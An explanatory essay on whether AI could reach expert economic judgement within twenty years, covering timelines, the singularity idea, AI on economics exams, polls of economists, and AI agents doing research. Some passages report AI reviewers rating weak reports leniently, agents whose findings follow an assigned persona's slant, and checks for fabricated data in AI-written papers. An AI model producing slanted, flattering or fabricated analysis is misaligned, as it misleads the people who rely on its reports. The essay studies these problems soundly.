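# Whether AI could reach expert-level economic judgement within twenty years, and whether a singularity could follow

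## What expert economic judgement, human-level AI and a singularity mean

People have asked since the first computers when artificial intelligence (AI) will think as well as they do. A narrower, more manageable question is whether, between December 2026 and the end of 2046, AI systems will come to reason about open-ended economic questions as well as skilled economists. Economics is a good test case because it includes both theory that an examiner can mark and many disputes with no agreed answer. Machines that reason as well as experts might also do AI research and so build better machines. Some writers expect that loop to end in a "singularity", a change so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. People who argue about these questions often use the same words to mean different things.

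### The parts of economic judgement

Economic judgement means reaching a defensible answer to an economic question when theory, data and values leave room for disagreement. It has at least five parts: knowing the theory, estimating cause and effect from data, forecasting, advising where experts disagree, and choosing which questions are worth asking. A government considering raising its minimum wage needs all of them.

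In the simplest textbook model, many employers compete for workers, so a worker earns roughly what an extra hour of their work brings in (the "marginal product"). If the legal minimum wage is above that amount, the worker loses the job. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago gave this reason when the Kent A. Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked about a $15 US minimum during the Covid pandemic. Kaplan wrote that many workers have a marginal product below $15 an hour. In another textbook model, a minimum wage can increase employment. Suppose a town has one large employer, with ten workers at $10 an hour, and the firm must offer $10.50 to attract an eleventh. It then has to pay everyone the new rate, so the eleventh worker costs $10.50 plus fifty cents for each of the other ten, or $15.50. If that worker would bring in $13, the firm does not hire. Under a legal minimum of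 $10.50, the firm has to pay everyone that rate anyway, so the extra worker adds only $10.50 to its costs and the firm hires. If the minimum were $15, the firm would again not hire that worker. An exam can test whether a person or an AI can work through both models.

Only data can show which model fits a real labour market, but nobody can observe what employment would have been without a rise in the minimum wage. Economists therefore compare places that raised it with similar places that didn't. The Nation's *The Score* describes a 2010 study that followed 1,381 US counties over sixteen years and found no effect on employment. Research in this style, which David Card and Alan Krueger made famous in the 1990s, changed opinion considerably. In the late 1940s, according to Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage*, 90 percent of polled economists agreed that raising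 the minimum wage increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers. In 2015, only 26 percent of a Chicago panel expected a $15 minimum to cut low-wage employment "substantially". The word "substantially" makes the two polls harder to compare, and sceptics, including the Cato Institute, doubt that the newer research settles the matter. Still, grading an AI by how well it agrees with experts is risky, because an AI that matched the 1940s consensus perfectly would have matched a view that many economists later gave up.

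Forecasting is a separate skill, because an effect measured in the past may not hold in the future. The Kent A. Clark Center's 2015 statement was a conditional forecast that if the federal minimum wage rose gradually to $15 by 2020, low-wage employment would be substantially lower than it would otherwise have been. The Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* reported that 26 percent of the panel agreed and 24 percent disagreed, with the largest group uncertain. When the $15 question came up again during the pandemic, Michael Greenstone of the University of Chicago pointed out that the increase was outside the range that existing studies cover, which is a good reason for doubt. The $30 minimum discussed in Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* is much further outside that range. Because Congress never passed the $15 minimum,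 nobody can score the 2015 forecasts. A fair test of forecasting needs questions whose answers will become known, such as what the employment rate in a given state will be a year after a minimum wage increase that is already law.

Economic advice involves value judgements. In an earlier poll on a $9 minimum wage, the Kent A. Clark Center found that 34 percent of its panel agreed the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 32 percent disagreed. But 47 percent thought the policy desirable on balance, while 11 percent did not. So at least 15 percent of the panel favoured the rise without having ruled out job losses. They were weighing gains to workers who keep their jobs against losses to those who do not, and a regression cannot determine how much weight each should get. A good adviser reports the split fairly and tells the minister which value judgement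 the recommendation rests on. Graders can check for that, though they will disagree more than they would when marking an exam.

The hardest part of economic judgement to test is the choice of question. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley complained that the Covid-era statement was badly worded, and that adding the word "substantially" would have drawn a plain "disagree". An economist could also ask whether to look at hours, prices or staff turnover instead of jobs, or whether a tax credit would do more for poor families at the same cost. There is no answer key for these choices, and other economists take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

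### Two definitions of human-level AI

Most forecasts concern all fields at once rather than economics alone. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define HLMI in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to set aside work for which being human is a requirement, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

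"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses an unusually exact one. LEAP is a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people whose forecasts in past tournaments proved accurate). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

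| | HLMI (AI Impacts) | AGI (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All tasks, physical ones included | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Share of tasks | Every task | At least 90% in each occupation |
| Human yardstick | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost | Below the human cost | Up to five times the human cost |
| Availability | Feasible to build | On sale |

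A system that did 95 percent of every desk job better than a top professional, but cost three times as much and could not wire a house, would be AGI by LEAP's definition but fall far short of HLMI. HLMI could also be reached without AGI in LEAP's sense, if a laboratory could build machines for every task but had not put any on sale.

Forecasts put HLMI earlier than AGI, although HLMI looks harder on paper, mostly because its definition includes physical work and the word "every". AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts round gave HLMI even odds by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), while LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Some of the difference arises because different people answered at different times, but wording also matters a great deal. When the AI Impacts team asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the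 date moved to 2098. In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) said they could not explain such gaps. They suggested that respondents may think of occupations as more physical than tasks, or may switch from considering what machines could do to what employers would adopt.

Looser definitions of human-level AI give earlier dates for its arrival. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3 percent said it already exists.

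Forecasts also depend on which stage of AI development the forecaster has in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it has measurable effects on society. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

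### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and it should give a probability for each year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. Readers can easily mistake it for the year it will happen, which hardly any forecaster means.

LEAP's AGI figures show how much a bare median hides. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The year 2050 applies only *if* that happens, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065 on the same condition. To get overall chances one multiplies by 0.8:

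- by 2039: 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent
- by 2050: 0.50 × 0.8 = 40 percent
- by 2065: 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 percent

So the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, not in 2050. Interpolating between the first two points gives roughly a one-in-three chance by the end of 2046. These estimates are approximate because each input is a median of many people's answers, but they are closer to the experts' view than the headline year is.

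In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045 to AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. That is about a three in four chance within the twenty-year window. The forecast has a typical shape, with seven years between the first two dates, eleven between the next two, and the remaining 25 percent spread over later decades. The dates spread out this way because such AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive much later than expected.

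A survey also has a spread that an individual forecast lacks, because the respondents disagree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 AI Impacts answers, merging the questions on tasks and occupations. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. But for 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than 1 percent and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. Adamczewski advises quoting at least two points on the curve and never the median year alone.

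### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/(*T* − *t*) does when it grows without limit as the time *t* approaches the date *T*. A quantity that doubles every ten years is still finite at every date, but one that takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, would double infinitely many times within twenty years. In practice a shortage of some kind would stop it first.

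The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the word "singularity" to discussions of technology. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute to his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever-faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He did not mention machine intelligence in that sentence. The statistician I. J. Good introduced that idea in 1965, when he coined "intelligence explosion" for what would follow once machines could design better machines.

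Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined the two ideas. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had apparently meant only ordinary progress. AI was one of several routes Vinge considered, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improved human biology. Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later gave the best-known date, about 2045. News stories often compare that date with survey results, as Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* does with the 2047 median for HLMI from the 2023 survey. It means little that the two dates are close, because the researchers were forecasting a capability and Kurzweil was forecasting a transformation.

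The terms now have fairly settled uses. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Grace and colleagues quantified it for their respondents as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years. A singularity is change so fast that past trends are no longer a guide, and economists use the word for growth that keeps accelerating.

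### Three claims that come apart

AI could match experts without speeding up its own improvement, and it could speed up its own improvement without causing explosive economic growth. Much writing on the subject treats these three outcomes as a single claim.

AI could match every economist alive without setting off an intelligence explosion. AI research needs computing power and time for experiments to run, and greater intelligence does not by itself shorten a three-month training run. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, lists other constraints, such as vague goals and the long wait to learn whether a new method helps. It cites a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8 percent chance that, within the next few years, six years' worth of AI progress would happen in two. The estimate rose to only 18 percent assuming that AI outperforms human researchers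 on month-long projects.

AI can speed up its own development before it matches experts in every field, and without disrupting the economy. In November 2026 the research group METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Even if it is correct, a doubling is not yet an explosion, in which each gain brings the next one sooner.

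Explosive growth is a further step, and most economists who study it do not expect it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. Economists who took that scenario as given still forecast annual US growth of only about 3.5 percent by 2050, a rate at which an economy doubles in twenty years. Without assuming any scenario, the survey's respondents expect 2.5 percent. Growth of ten times that, 25 percent, would double the economy in about three years. Others think the economists are too cautious. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Respondents disagreed about the long-run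 economy mostly because they differed on how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they differed on how fast AI will improve.

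## How AI does on economics exams and against panels of economists

Theory is the easiest of the five parts of economic judgement to test, because an examiner can write down the right answer in advance. In early 2023 two American economists, Bryan Caplan and Steven Landsburg, gave chatbots their own undergraduate exams. Caplan was sceptical at first but soon changed his mind, while Landsburg concluded that students had nothing to fear from the chatbots.

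### The exams of 2023

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, is suspicious of new technology because he thinks at least 95 percent of it falls far short of what people claim for it. ChatGPT's answers to a labour economics midterm seemed to support this view, earning 31 out of 100, a D. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, then proposed a bet, and Caplan laid out the terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choosing will sit Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each, and Caplan will mark it as he would a student. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five. If the marking seems unfair, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an exam with an older one.

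Within three months, GPT-4 came out and got an A on the same midterm. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 73, where an A starts at 60, and would have ranked fourth in the class. Caplan would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and a mix of A's and B's by 2029. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked a second set of GPT-4's answers, trying to be as strict as Caplan, and gave them 66. Caplan had discussed the exam online, and there was some worry that it was in GPT-4's training data, so he tried a midterm from a new course. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class.

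One question on the first exam is whether car mechanics' wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing them and the quality of their work does not improve. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics while customers want repairs as much as before. GPT-4 answered no, because customers might refuse to pay more for the same quality, and got 3 out of 10 on this basic supply-and-demand question. But it got full marks on two questions about what a named author had argued in the assigned reading, which account for 20 of its 73 points.

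Luck and the examiner's opinions also affected the marks. GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's run and "true" in Barnett's when asked whether badly working credit markets should make a selfish person keener to stay in education. On the new exam, it lost a third of the marks on a question about universal basic income, partly for not saying that the point of an experiment would be to convince believers that the policy is misguided. One reader complained that Caplan was deducting marks for political disagreement.

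The results were very different on Landsburg's exam from a second-year course at the University of Rochester. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, Landsburg (2023) gave ChatGPT zero out of 90 and GPT-4 four out of 90. In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears for the same price. Students are asked which fruit a shopper should buy if they like both equally and care about society's resources.

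Suppose an apple sold by a monopolist and a pear sold in a competitive market both cost $1. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more, so the pear uses up about a dollar's worth of land and labour. A monopolist charges more than that cost, so the apple may use up only 60 cents' worth. A shopper who wants to save resources should therefore buy the apple. GPT-4 chose the pear and explained, correctly, that monopolies are inefficient. But they are inefficient because they sell too little, which is a reason to buy one more apple. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus, by many accounts the leading model at the time, made the same mistake a year later. It reached the right answer after several rounds of leading questions, but that is little help to a user who doesn't already know the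 answer.

Students also lose marks on Landsburg's other questions if they recite the textbook without thinking about how people will react. In one, 100 people are queuing for cheap raspberries while the government hands out free coffee, which costs the government $1 a cup and is worth 75 cents to each of them. GPT-4 subtracted the coffee's value from its cost and put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer is $100, because free coffee attracts more people to the queue until the extra waiting cancels out the benefit.

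The gap between 4 percent and 73 percent is partly due to marking. Caplan gave partial credit freely, while Landsburg gave none for a profit calculation that looked fine, because he thought students should be able to do it before the course begins. Landsburg's answer key also had errors. In a question about a grocery monopoly, he first put the monopoly price at $4 a pound and later corrected it to $7.50. At $7.50, each family would lose about $45 a month in benefit from groceries. No family in the example would pay more than $25 a month for housing, so all twenty families would leave town, but the key has four leaving. GPT-4 still deserved its zero because it had the monopolist charge the competitive price.

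### Trick questions and newer models

The bet is still open. Caplan's page with the terms showed no settlement in December 2025, and the deadline is two years away. In 2023 Caplan refused to concede, but he gave himself only a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning, and only by luck. In February 2025, a play-money market listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* on the prediction site Manifold put his chance at 7 percent. Even that looks too high, since a 2023 model got an A on both midterms it took. It is harder to judge how current AI would do on Landsburg's exam, because the education archive of his blog, The Big Questions, showed no retest with a newer model as of November 2026.

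Some indirect evidence on trick questions comes from the economist Scott Sumner, who asked on Econlib in December 2024 what happens to the quantity of oil produced and consumed if the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The answer depends on why the price rose. The quantity rises if demand went up and falls if supply went down. GPT-4o mini, a small model, answered that people would consume less while firms produced more, which is impossible in equilibrium because the two quantities are equal. Readers then tried o1, a larger OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before it answers. It got the question right, in one reader's case after 16 seconds.

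Sumner accepted the result but still denied that o1 was a good economist, citing its essay on why inflation is hard to predict. The essay listed changes in the "velocity" of money, lightly regulated lenders and global financial flows as separate causes of the looser link between money and prices. Velocity is total spending divided by the stock of money, so a change in velocity *is* the looser link, and the other two might help explain it. An economist who understood the definition would not have listed velocity as a separate cause. However, the prompt had told o1 what conclusion to reach. When a reader asked for the best arguments on both sides of a related question, Sumner thought the reply was better than many economics students would manage, though still well short of Sumner's own standard.

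Writing questions that the best models get wrong has become difficult. *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam*, from Economist Writing Every Day, is an economist's account of contributing to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The organisers accepted a question only if every model they tried got it wrong, and often several models failed but one succeeded. The models were also very uneven, answering one question better than a specialist would and the next worse than a child would.

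Toda (2026), an economist at Emory University, set a much harder task in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, giving several AI systems four published theory papers that contain known errors. None of them found a true error without substantial human guidance. With guidance, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 constructed valid counterexamples to a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole and repaired a proof in another paper more elegantly than the published correction had. The model may have seen relevant material in training, which makes its success harder to interpret. Toda found Claude Opus 4.8 weaker at the mathematics but stronger in economic judgement. So by 2026 at least one model could do graduate-level theory, but only after someone had directed it to the right place.

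### Fifteen models against the Clark Center's panels

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tests whether AI models judge as expert economists do, which an undergraduate exam cannot show. It uses the Kent A. Clark Center's polls, the same ones in which economists split over the $15 minimum wage. The data include 45,983 responses that 179 economists gave to 885 propositions between November 2011 and January 2026. Gürdal and Torul put these propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model had to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give its reasons in one or two sentences and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

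The main measure is how often a model picks the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, at 64.6 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.9 percent, and Grok 4.1 came last at 45.2 percent. Thirteen of the 15 models beat the average panel member, who picks the most common answer only 52.4 percent of the time, even though each member's own vote helps decide which answer that is.

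| | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the commonest answer | 52.4% | 45.2% to 64.6% |
| Two of them gave the same answer | 39.1% | 69.4% |
| The same, on the most disputed third of questions | 31.2% | 61.0% |
| Answered "strongly agree" | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Answered "agree" | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 5.78 | 7.47 |

These scores don't show that most of the models are better economists than the panel. Someone who always guessed the majority view would score 100 percent without having an opinion about anything, and the majority can change its mind, as it did on the minimum wage. The ranking of the models is another reason for doubt, since GPT-4o, from 2024, picked the most common answer 61.4 percent of the time and the newer, more capable GPT-5.1 did so 58.3 percent of the time. The correlation between a model's answers and the economists' *average* answer, which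 the same study also measured, fits the models' progress better. It rose from 0.51 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.58 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models do worst where economists disagree. Their errors also rose with the year of the poll, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. They read this as a sign that models depend on a clear consensus in their training data. That may be right, but some of the drop in accuracy would occur with any model. If 35 percent of a panel agrees, 33 percent is uncertain and the rest disagrees, a model that answers "uncertain" is barely wrong, yet the study counts it as a miss. Economists also match each other less on such questions.

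Gürdal and Torul sorted the propositions by their wording into 751 about what is the case and 134 about what ought to be done. Every model did worse on the second group, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. Most models agreed with Nobel laureates more often than with other panel members on the same question, typically by about two percentage points.

A more direct test of whether models reason or remember compares their errors on polls published before and after their training data ends. If a model has merely absorbed what economists said, its errors should jump after that date. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors jumped by 0.21 of a step on the five-step scale, or roughly one extra step for every five questions. Claude 3 Haiku's showed no detectable jump. The test needs a long run of later polls, so both models date from 2024, and it covers none of the models people use now. One clear jump out of two is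 also weak evidence. Questions published after Gemini's cutoff may just have been harder, although the paper's finding that the trend over time mostly reflects disagreement makes this less likely.

### Recovering a graded opinion from a model's reasons

The near-total absence of "strongly agree" is odd, since economists choose it about one time in eight. Gürdal and Torul suspected that training had taught the models to sound moderate, and that the sentences in which they gave their reasons would reveal stronger views. To find out, they used a method that compares texts by meaning:

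1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications for each proposition, one for each possible answer.
2. Another program turned every justification, and every model's stated reasons, into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The authors measured how close the model's reasons were to each of the five samples, and converted the five similarities into shares that add up to 100 percent.

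The conversion is designed to exaggerate small differences in similarity. If *s*ₖ is the similarity to sample *k*, the share for that answer is exp(*s*ₖ/0.01) divided by the sum of the same expression over all five samples. Suppose a model's reasons score 0.80 against the "agree" sample, 0.79 against "strongly agree", 0.76 against "uncertain" and much less against the others. The shares are then about 72, 27 and 1 percent. If the answers are numbered from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", the graded opinion is 4.25, slightly stronger than "agree".

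Measured this way, "strongly agree" rose from 0.1 to 22.3 percent of answers, and "strongly disagree" reached 13.9 percent, compared with 3.1 percent among the economists. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning is much more opinionated than their votes. But the method may simply add noise. People agree and strongly agree with a proposition for mostly the same reasons, so a one-sentence justification may land nearer to either sample largely by chance, and the formula then magnifies that difference. Exact matches with the economists also fell, to between 28.5 and 38.3 percent, as one would expect if the method added noise. Testing it on the economists' own written comments would help settle the matter, because the strength of their opinions is on record.

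The gap in confidence is easier to interpret, but it does not mean that every model is overconfident. Grok 4.1 clearly is, with an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10 and the lowest match rate, but GPT-5.2 is not, with confidence of 6.7 and a match rate of 64 percent. Gürdal and Torul also calculated the typical gap between stated confidence and match rate, and 13 of the 15 models had a smaller gap than the economists. Part of the reason is that economists report how confident they are of being right, not of matching the panel, and the most confident panel members often hold minority views. The models' main weakness is on disputed questions. In some clusters of finance and macroeconomics questions, they matched the most common answer less than 40 percent of the time but were about as confident as on other questions.

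A minister who consults five chatbots instead of one will probably also get less variety in the answers than they expect. Two models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time, and whether they came from the same company made little difference. Even on the most disputed questions, two models agreed about twice as often as two economists did.

Gürdal and Torul used a single prompt and switched off extended reasoning except in two DeepSeek models that always use it. Sumner's oil question suggests that doing so could matter a lot. The two DeepSeek models did not do especially well, at 56.1 and 51.6 percent, but careful reasoning does not necessarily bring anyone closer to the majority view. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since the study, including those that Toda tested. The results are best taken as a lower bound on what AI could do in late 2026, and as good evidence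 that models of early 2026 could reproduce mainstream opinion about as well as a member of the panel.

### Reviewing reports and making decisions

Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, tested OpenAI's GPT models on reviewing work that economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had already done. The IMF examines each member country's economy, usually every year, and publishes a staff report. Its economists had graded 543 of these reports from 2016 to 2024 on how well they connected the financial system to the wider economy, identified risks and drew policy advice from them. The models received the same questionnaire, which used grades from 1 to 4 and, for recent years, included 40 yes-or-no questions.

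For the 2024 reports, the more advanced models gave the economists' answer to the yes-or-no questions 76 to 81 percent of the time. For the grades, Ganum and Atashbar counted a model as correct if its grade and the economists' grade were both at least 3 or both below 3. The advanced models were correct for 71 to 75 percent of those reports. They hardly ever gave exactly the same grade as the economists, as expected on a scale with steps of 0.1, but o1 and GPT-4.1 came within one point about 97 percent of the time.

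The models erred mostly by rating reports too highly. The o1 model recognised over 90 percent of the reports that economists rated highly, but economists agreed with only 71 percent of its high ratings. Together with its 75 percent accuracy, these figures imply that economists rated about 55 percent of the reports highly, and that o1 gave high ratings to nearly half of the ones they considered weak. This leniency is a serious fault in a reviewer whose job is to catch weak analysis. It also makes the improvement over time harder to interpret, because a lenient marker becomes more accurate as the work improves. The same models did worse on older reports, and Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the reports themselves may have got better.

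Some disagreements were about what counts as a proper answer. One question asked whether a report discussed financial policies beyond those on a given list. The models often answered yes because the report mentioned policies such as deposit insurance or financial technology. The economists answered no because the report didn't discuss them in any substance. Newer models handled a similar problem better, and could tell a passage about climate policy from one about the risks that climate change poses to banks. Including worked examples of economists' grades in the prompt also helped, so some of the models' apparent lack of judgement may be due to incomplete instructions.

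In all these tests the model gets the relevant facts and answers once, whereas a firm setting a price has to find the facts out. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents that must buy supplies, schedule work or set prices without knowing in advance how their environment behaves. In the pricing task, the agent has to try a price, see how much it sells and adjust. A computer generates the tasks at whatever difficulty the researchers choose, so a model cannot have memorised the answers and the tests can get harder as models improve. This design removes two of the main problems with both the exams and the polls, since the score depends on the agent's results rather than on agreement with an examiner or a panel.

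Fish and colleagues use what they call litmus tests for choices that have no correct answer. These tests measure which way a model leans when it has to choose between, for example, higher output for a company and more equal pay for its workers. A minister who planned to take a model's advice on the minimum wage would want to know the result.

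## How AI does at economic research and policy analysis

Unlike an exam or a poll, an economic study can take months, most of which goes on finding data, choosing a method, writing code and checking whether the result holds up. AI agents, language models that can run code, read the output and decide what to do next, now attempt all of these tasks. In 2026 several groups compared the agents' work with that of human economists.

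### The same question for 146 teams and three AI systems

The most direct comparison comes from a Federal Reserve working paper by the economist Serafin Grundl, in which three AI systems and 146 teams of human researchers estimated how DACA affected full-time employment. DACA is a US programme that since 2012 has let some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work legally. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) explains that everyone completed three tasks with the same data and instructions. The first left nearly every choice open, the second prescribed a research design, and the third allowed even less freedom.

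Economists often answer such questions with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose full-time employment rises from 60 to 66 percent among immigrants who qualify for the programme, and from 62 to 65 percent among similar immigrants who are slightly too old for it. The first group gained six percentage points and the second gained three, so the estimated effect is three points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have gained equally without the programme. Researchers also have to decide who counts as eligible, which years to include and what makes a fair comparison group, and careful researchers can choose differently.

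The median AI estimate of DACA's effect was close to the median human one, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. Separate runs of the same model produced quite different estimates, but more of the human estimates were far from the rest. The post suggests that AI may therefore make things up less often than people do. That is possible, but nobody knows the true effect, so an unusual estimate need not be wrong. The AI estimates may also be closer together because agents make the same choices, much as the chatbots in Gürdal and Torul's study agreed with one another more often than economists did.

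*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two AI agents with human teams on an immigration question. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams', but on one outcome, a combined social-policy scale, both agents differed from the teams in the same direction. The agents had apparently built the scale from a more uniform set of items, while the human teams used theory to choose theirs.

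Similar medians also don't make a single run reliable. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on the same data often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and the disagreement remained after an audit removed faulty runs. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude agents studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange. A single choice, such as how to measure trading volume, explained up to 95 percent of the variation in their estimates. Written reviews by AI hardly narrowed the range of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated papers narrowed it, but only because the agents imitated them. Some choices that human researchers make never appeared in the agents' work.

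Human teams also disagree a great deal, so none of this puts AI behind them, but it does mean that a user can steer an agent's findings, perhaps without noticing. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that changing an agent's persona was enough to produce opposite conclusions from the same data, in line with each persona's beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72 percent of the ideological gap in the humans' estimates. Yet 78 percent of the agents' reports passed review by a majority of human experts, and 86 percent passed an AI review, so a minister who saw only the final report would have trouble spotting the slant. Miao and colleagues propose running many agents and logging the whole range of plausible analyses, which would be far too expensive with human teams.

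### Checking published results

A careful adviser may want to check that a study's data and code produce its published numbers. The Institute for Replication tested AI on this task in an experiment known as AI Games. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal supervision.

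The teams without AI reproduced the published results 94 percent of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91 percent and the AI-led teams 37 percent. The AI-led teams also found fewer errors, proposed weaker extra checks and took longer.

The 37 percent figure is probably out of date. Brodeur and colleagues call it a likely lower bound, and the teams used ChatGPT rather than a specialised coding agent that runs and debugs code by itself. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for two such agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Having the original code matters, though. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, agents without it recovered a study's qualitative conclusion but not its exact estimates.

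The experiment also found that teams without AI caught significantly more major coding errors than teams assisted by ChatGPT. Better models may not fix this problem. Perhaps people check less carefully when a chatbot has already looked, in which case a more reliable chatbot would miss fewer errors but also make its users less watchful.

### How Project APE produces a paper

In both of these trials, somebody else had already chosen the question. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) largely leaves that to AI as well. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab launched it because most policies never get a rigorous evaluation. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* sets out most of the process, and Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) adds what the human does at the start:

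1. A person answers a few questions about the policy area, the method, the period of the data and how much risk to take.
2. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, proposes research questions, and other models rank them.
3. The agent records a research plan before it analyses anything, with a time stamp to prove it, as SourcePulse's *ape-papers* explains.
4. It downloads real data from public sources. If the data it needs are not available, it has to change the question.
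5. It runs the analysis and writes the paper. Other models then review the design, theory, tables and prose, and write referee reports, after which the agent revises.
6. Automatic checks look for fabricated data in the code and test whether the results replicate. A paper that fails gets extra losses in the tournament.
7. A Google model compares the paper with a rival without knowing which one AI wrote. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models can favour whichever text comes first.

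The competing papers include articles from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Microsoft's TrueSkill system uses the wins and losses to estimate each paper's quality and how uncertain that estimate is, then ranks papers by the estimate minus three times the uncertainty. A paper with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 13, and would rise to 22 if further matches left the estimate unchanged and cut the uncertainty to 1.

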